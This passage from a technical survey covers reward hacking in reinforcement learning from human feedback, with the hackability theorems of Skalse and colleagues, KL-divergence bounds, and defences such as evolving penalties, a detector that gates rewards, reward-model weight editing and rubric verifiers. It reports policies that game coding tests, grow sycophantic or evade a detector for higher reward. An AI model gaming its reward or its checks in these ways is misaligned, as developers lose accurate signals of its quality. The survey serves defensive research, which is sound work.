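Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced the problem to a lack of variety in the edits. In their example, a picture shows two children eating pizza, and an editor makes a true statement false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on such edits can learn to check only the verb. It then misses a statement that wrongly mentions three children, an error that a model trained on ordinary data might have caught.

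They tested this with the language model RoBERTa. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and each edited set contained one type of edit. The table shows accuracy on three types of test edit, averaged over five random seeds.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
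| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on one narrow type of edit raised accuracy on that type by 4 or 5 points but usually lowered it on the others. The largest drop was 14 points, on negation after training on insertions. Training on whole-phrase replacements, a broader type of edit, did less harm, raising accuracy on three of the five other types and lowering it by 2.5 points on negation and 3.1 on changes of quantity. Some of these averages are uncertain, with standard deviations of up to 5 points.

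A simplified linear model gives one reason for the losses. If editors change only some of the features that determine the answer, the unchanged ones no longer help to predict the label, so they appear as irrelevant to it as the biases do. Joshi and He prove that, under their assumptions, edits covering less than about 77% of the total strength of the relevant features leave the model with a larger error than no edits.

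The edits also strengthened an existing bias. Editors often made a statement false by adding a word such as "not", so negation predicted the label even better than before. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7% on examples where negation suggests the wrong label.

The risk depends on the kind of corrective pair. Srivastava and colleagues use pairs that vary one quality of an answer at a time. If most of them varied accuracy, a reward model might learn to give relevance too little weight. Other pairs add padding or jargon, which should not matter, and keep the original label. Their main risk is that the model overcorrects or learns to recognise only one way of padding.

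Later tests on reward models are more favourable than those of 2020, but the gains are similarly narrow. In a study by He and colleagues, which included the control needed in light of Huang and colleagues' result, training on debiased pairs improved scores on tests of bias more than training on an equal number of ordinary pairs, though only slightly for one of the three models. When Liu, Bo and colleagues retrained eight reward models on some exploits, the models' resistance to those exploits improved much more than their resistance to others.

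### What the theorems prove

Under the strict definition used by Skalse and colleagues, a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order. By this standard, their results largely rule out a reward model that is safe to optimise, however much it is retrained. They assume a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

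If all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy reward can be unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. The same is true for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy along with every small variation of its probabilities. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not help, because both sets contain open sets.

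With one prompt, a policy's expected reward is the sum of each answer's reward times its probability, so it is linear in the probabilities. Unless the two reward functions differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor, some change in the probabilities raises one expected reward and lowers the other. If a policy is in an open set, a small enough change in that direction keeps it in the set.

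An example with three answers shows how strict this is. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy's scores are 1, 0.6 and 0, so the proxy ranks every pair of answers correctly. One policy always gives the second answer, while another gives the first answer 55% of the time and the third 45%. The mixed policy has a higher true reward than the other (0.55 against 0.50) but a lower proxy score (0.55 against 0.60). The proxy is therefore hackable, even though a policy that fully maximises it always gives the best answer.

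Safe proxies exist for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward, some non-constant proxy treats some unequal policies as equal but never reverses the order of any two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on a single line when each is plotted by how often it takes each action in each situation. The theorem does not guarantee that retraining will find such a proxy.

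A second theoretical result comes from Fluri and colleagues (2025), whom Lamparth and colleagues cite. They showed that low average error on the training data does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. Regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best available policy. The result is plausible because a rare answer contributes little to the average. If the average error is 0.01 and an answer makes up one thousandth of the training distribution, the error on that answer could be as large as 10.

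The same arithmetic shows when training data coverage limits the problem. If the average error is ε and every possible answer makes up at least a share m of the training data, no single error exceeds ε/m, and regret is at most 2ε/m. This bound can be useful when there are only a handful of possible answers, but for long texts most possible answers have a share so close to zero that it is useless.

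Holding a policy near its starting point does not escape Skalse and colleagues' theorem, since even a small region around the starting policy normally contains an open set. What changes is how much harm the wrong rankings can do. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a standard inequality limits the change in a policy's expected true reward to the square root of half its KL divergence. At 0.02 nats, the true reward can fall by at most 0.1, however bad the reward model. At 2 nats, the limit reaches 1 and rules out nothing. (This applies to the KL divergence of whole answers; some studies report it per token, which gives much smaller numbers.)

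Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability does not account for the size of a mistake or how likely training is to reach it. It also includes harmless cases, such as a brilliant but complicated policy that the proxy scores too low and training would never find. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and that careful developers had usually avoided reward hacking. Still, they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, so developers should limit how far they optimise them and validate the resulting policy before deployment.

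### How long a reward model has to hold

A reward model only needs to hold for the amount of optimisation developers plan, with the policy, prompts and training method they intend to use. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adopts a less demanding standard, in which hacking means ending up worse than the reference policy. It proves that, under its assumptions, the repaired reward function cannot be hacked in this sense. The planned amount of optimisation still matters, since one repaired reward function in its experiments failed under much longer training.

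KL divergence roughly indicates which exploits a given run can reach, because making a rare kind of answer common increases it. The table shows the minimum KL divergence, in nats, needed for a policy to produce an exploit in a given share of its answers.

| Exploit's share under the starting model | 10% of answers | Half of answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
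| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 13.8 |

A run that stops at 5 nats can fill most of its answers with the first exploit but cannot reach half with the second. Developers planning such a run should therefore correct the common exploits first and may be able to leave very rare ones alone. But the limit applies to all exploits together. A thousand exploits that each occur in one answer out of a million have a combined share of one in a thousand, so the policy can spread its answers across them using no more nats than the first exploit requires. The number of separate exploits matters for the same reason as in the toy calculation.

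More varied pairs are the most promising way to deal with the number of possible exploits. When Joshi and He increased the number of edit types in a training set but kept it at 1,400 examples, accuracy on a different dataset rose. Simply adding more edited examples helped only up to about 2,000, after which ordinary data did better. A developer with a fixed budget should probably cover many kinds of exploit with a few pairs each.

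Protection can sometimes extend to exploits outside the training data. Beigi and colleagues trained a detector to recognise exploits from a reward model's internal representations, and a detector trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others. They found that exploitation itself also transferred, as a policy trained to game coding tests became more sycophantic, although it had not been rewarded for flattery. Both results suggest that different exploits share some structure, which would let one correction fix many errors. However, the detector worked alongside the reward model, and retraining on varied pairs has yet to be shown to protect policy training in the same way.

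## When to retrain, and what to use beside or instead of retraining

Instead of retraining the reward model on new pairs, developers can adjust the reward while the policy trains, edit the reward model directly, change its training loss, combine several reward models, or replace the preference reward model with a program or a written rubric. They can also combine most of these methods with retraining.

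### Writing penalties while the policy trains

The team that ran the clinical counselling experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* proposes a method called Dynalize, which leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score. The reward at training step t is

r(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ · Σ h_j(x, y)

The sum covers every penalty in force at that step. The term h_j is 1 if a judge finds behaviour j in the answer and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. Suppose one reply scores 1.4 but opens with filler and asks several questions at once, while a plainer reply to the same prompt scores 0.9. If both behaviours are penalised, the first reply's reward drops to 0.4 and training favours the plainer one.

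Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads two of the policy's answers to each of 16 prompts. Labels show which answers scored above the average for their prompt, because training reinforces those answers. The model looks for bad habits among them and can add one penalty at a time, if the behaviour appears under at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled answers triggers it. The review runs in the background, so training does not pause for it.

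The team trained a policy with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on each of two tasks. The table shows scores on external benchmarks.

| Task | Reward | Peak | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical counselling (scale of 1 to 6) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Clinical counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing (scale of 0 to 100) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
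| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

Scores still fell after the peak, but by 0.12 instead of 0.32 in counselling and by 1.6 instead of 4.1 in creative writing. The peaks were also higher, so the penalties did more than postpone the decline. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and judged the results, which could have favoured the method. In counselling, the advantage late in training was 0.45 points with GLM 5.2 as judge, and 0.46 and 0.64 with two other judges. Only GLM 5.2 scored the creative writing.

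Penalties also improved results when the team used them with the retrained reward model, so developers need not choose between the two defences.

Dynalize can only respond to an exploit that already appears in the policy's answers. In counselling, the share of replies opening with "Okay" grew as it did without penalties until a penalty explicitly covering it took effect. Rare exploits can go unnoticed for longer. If 1% of answers contain an exploit, independently of the prompt, a review has about a 4% chance of finding it under at least two prompts. If 10% of answers contain it, the chance is 84%. The judge also adds computation to every run because it has to read every answer. A badly worded penalty would punish good answers along with bad ones.

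### Gating the reward with a trained detector

Adversarial Reward Auditing, the method of Beigi and colleagues, trains its defence before the policy run. A hacking policy searches for exploits in a fixed reward model while a detector learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal representations. The hacking policy earns more if it escapes detection, so the detector has to keep up with new exploits. Developers then freeze the detector and train the ordinary policy on

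gated reward = R(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

where A is the detector's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. The best value of γ was 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code gaming. In a test on high-scoring answers, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits, although the reward model scored the two groups almost equally. With γ = 2, an answer at the first average keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps 4%. The formula needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

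The table gives results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B. InfoRM is a method that compresses the reward model's internal representation to discard irrelevant information.

| Defence | Sycophancy rate | Code-gaming rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% | 66.9 |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 36.1% | 65.2 |
| Reward model retrained on the hacking policy's exploits | 43.1% | 32.3% | 70.4 |
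| Reward gated by the detector | 36.4% | 18.4% | 78.6 |

This comparison is unusually direct because retraining and gating drew on the same hacking policy. Gating reduced both kinds of exploit more than retraining did, and helpfulness barely fell. Beigi and colleagues explain that retraining the reward model is a one-time fix, whereas the detector checks every answer. However, they retrained only once, and a second round might have narrowed the gap.

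The detector is weaker on exploits unlike those it was trained on. A detector trained on sycophancy scored 0.58 at recognising code gaming, and one trained on length scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The method also requires access to the reward model's internal representations. Beigi and colleagues warn that it may miss exploits that look like real improvements in those representations, as well as faults that come from the preference data. An annotator bias towards lists could fall into both groups.

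### Editing the reward model without retraining it

A reward model usually computes its score in two stages. A large network turns the prompt and answer into a vector h, and an output layer multiplies h by a fixed vector of weights, w. HARVE, the method that Liu, Bo and colleagues introduced with RewardHackBench, changes only w:

1. Collect pairs in which the reward model scores an answer containing a known exploit above a sound one.
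2. For each kind of exploit, average the difference between the two answers' vectors. This gives a direction associated with that exploit.
3. Find the part of w that lies in the space spanned by these directions, and subtract α times that part from w.

In two dimensions, suppose w = (3, 4) and the exploit's direction is (1, 0). With α = 1, the new weights are (0, 4) and the exploit no longer affects the score. With α = 1.25, they are (−0.75, 4) and the exploit lowers the score. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5 for their eight reward models, so every edited model penalises the chosen exploits.

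The table shows how often, on average, the eight reward models preferred the sound answer. Each model's targets were the three or four professional exploits on which it did worst.

| Reward models | Targeted exploits | Other exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned on corrective and ordinary pairs | 70% | 82% |
| Edited with HARVE | 86% | 81% |

Liu, Bo and colleagues report a 21-point gain on targeted exploits, but the results they list for the eight models average 24. Editing had little effect on other exploits, and three of the models did slightly worse on them.

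Fine-tuning was disadvantaged in this comparison because the training set held only about 20 pairs for each professional exploit. Editing is clearly the better choice with so few examples, but the result might differ with the thousand or so pairs of an Adv-RM round. Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train a policy on any edited model. HARVE can miss any exploit for which developers have no examples, and it cannot cleanly remove an exploit whose direction overlaps with that of real quality.

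### Removing a named bias through the training loss

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, keep the preference pairs and change the loss. Each pair needs an extra label for the bias, such as whether the chosen answer is the longer one. A small classifier tries to predict this label from the reward model's internal representations of the two answers, and the reward model trains to minimise

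Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (information about the bias in the representations)

The second term is the average log probability that the classifier assigns to a pair's own label, minus the average it assigns to the labels of all pairs in the batch. If the labels split evenly and the classifier assigns 90% probability to the right one, the term is log 0.9 − ½(log 0.9 + log 0.1) = 1.1. It falls to zero when the classifier does no better than chance.

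In one test, false preferences for bold type and lists were added to the training data. An ordinary reward model then favoured bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, while the corrected model favoured them 51.2% and 52.0% of the time. On real data the correction had a smaller effect, reducing the correlation between length and score from 0.53 to 0.47. Even so, a policy trained with PPO on the corrected model averaged 66.2% over nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for the baseline.

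The method works only on biases that developers have named and labelled. It also trains the reward model to give the feature no weight at all, which suits planted formatting but not length, since longer answers are sometimes better for being more complete. Correcting several biases at once can weaken the effect. When Li and colleagues corrected sycophancy alone, accuracy on pairs where the worse answer opened with planted agreement rose from 82.6% to 88.6%, but it rose only to 84.4% when they corrected length too.

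### Reshaping scores and combining reward models

Reward shaping applies a fixed formula to the reward model's score before the policy trains on it. One option is a function that levels off, such as the logistic function. Raising a score from 0 to 3 then adds 0.45 to the reward, but raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.04, so the policy gains little by pushing an exploit to extremes. Such a function keeps the answers in the same order, however, so a bad answer that outscored a good one still does, and best-of-n sampling would pick the same answers as before.

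A length penalty can change how answers are ranked, but it may also penalise useful detail. In Li and colleagues' comparison, subtracting 0.001 points per token lowered one policy's average accuracy from the baseline's 62.8% to 61.4%, with a large loss in mathematics. With a different starting model, the same penalty raised the average from 55.7% to 56.5%. The stronger penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested made answers more confident and less accurate. Reward shaping is a low-effort first measure for a simple fault, but its formula needs testing on each policy.

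An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses their mean or, more cautiously, their lowest score. Ensembles are most useful against chance errors in individual models. If three models score an exploit 4.0, 3.8 and −1.0, the mean is 2.3 and the minimum is −1.0. But if all three share the error and score it 4.0, 3.8 and 3.9, the minimum is still 3.8. This is why Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, averaging several models lowered sycophancy only 4 points more than a KL penalty did, and helpfulness also fell.

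### When a program or a rubric can replace the reward model

A preference reward model is unnecessary where a program can check the result, as with the final answer to a maths problem or code that must pass tests. Policies can train on such rewards for much longer before exploiting them. But the reward reflects only what the program checks, so coding tests should be hidden from the policy and cover more cases than the policy can predict.

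For open-ended questions, developers can write a rubric of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model called the verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. This makes the reward easier to inspect and correct, but policies exploit rubrics too.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong verifier. At regular checkpoints, three leading models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of criteria the verifier had newly credited that all three models rejected. With the weak verifier, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier,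 it stayed between 15% and 28% across both subjects. The weak verifier often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or only mentioned the right topic.

A stronger verifier cannot fix an incomplete rubric. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, and far less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues call this imbalance a plausible but unproven cause.

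The choice of gold score also matters. The same policy kept improving until the end of training on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that also uses rubrics. Developers who relied on that benchmark would have missed the decline that appeared when the judges evaluated the policy without a rubric.

Researchers are now developing defences for rubrics that resemble those for reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step, so the rubric keeps changing as the policy trains. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training, much as retraining repairs a reward model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in the judge to study how reward hacking begins.

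A rubric is a reasonable replacement when experts can write down most of what matters, including what to avoid, and an accurate verifier is affordable. A preference model remains useful for counselling or fiction, where much of what makes an answer good is hard to list. Dynalize combines the two approaches by adding written descriptions of faults to a learned measure of quality.

### Choosing a defence

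The experiments do not rank these defences under the same conditions, so the following procedure is a judgement based on how the defences work and on their results.

1. **Look for an independent measure of quality.** If a program can check the answers reliably, use it as the reward. Otherwise, choose human grading or a benchmark that the reward model and its labellers did not shape. Without such a measure, developers cannot tell whether any defence has worked, so they should keep the run short and spend money on human grading first.
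2. **Decide how long the policy will train.** Run a policy on the current reward model and track the independent measure. If it is still rising at the planned stopping point, no repair is needed for that run. If it peaks earlier but the policy is already good enough, stop at the peak.
3. **Ask whether the fault has a name.** For a named fault, measure how often people like the feature, then make debiased pairs or add a term to the loss. HARVE is a quick alternative when only a few examples exist. If nobody can name the fault, use an adversarial search before training, or penalties during it.
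4. **Count how many policies will use the reward model.** Retraining suits a reward model that will train many policies, because each one benefits from the correction. For a single run, penalties avoid the delay of retraining and restarting.

As a rough illustration of the last step, if a judge added 20% (an assumed figure) to a policy run of 192 A100-hours, penalties would take about 38 A100-hours per run. A 224-hour round of Adv-RM would then take less compute than penalties after six runs, but only if the retrained model stays reliable for all six.

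For example, a company might train a new customer-support model every month with the same reward model, and find from its staff's weekly grades of sampled answers that the reward model overrates jargon. The company should retrain the reward model because it has identified a specific fault, will use the reward model many times, and has human grades as an independent measure. Retraining would not require an adversarial policy, so the round would take far less compute than a round of Adv-RM. The new preference pairs should include some in which the technical answer is better. Before adopting the new reward model, the company should compare policies trained on the old and new ones. If it uses penalties in later runs, it can use the faults they reveal to create pairs for the next round.

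A small studio, by contrast, might be training one model to write short stories, using a public reward model. It plans a long run and does not know which habits the policy will pick up. Retraining the reward model before the run would mean paying for a search that might find only strange text no ordinary policy would write. The studio would do better to use penalties during training, along with a judge from a different model family and a few readers who compare stories from successive checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint produced each story. The readers should see many stories at once so that they notice repeated themes. If their ratings fall while the reward keeps rising, the studio should stop and keep the best checkpoint. Retraining would become worthwhile if the studio decided to train a series of models with the same reward model.
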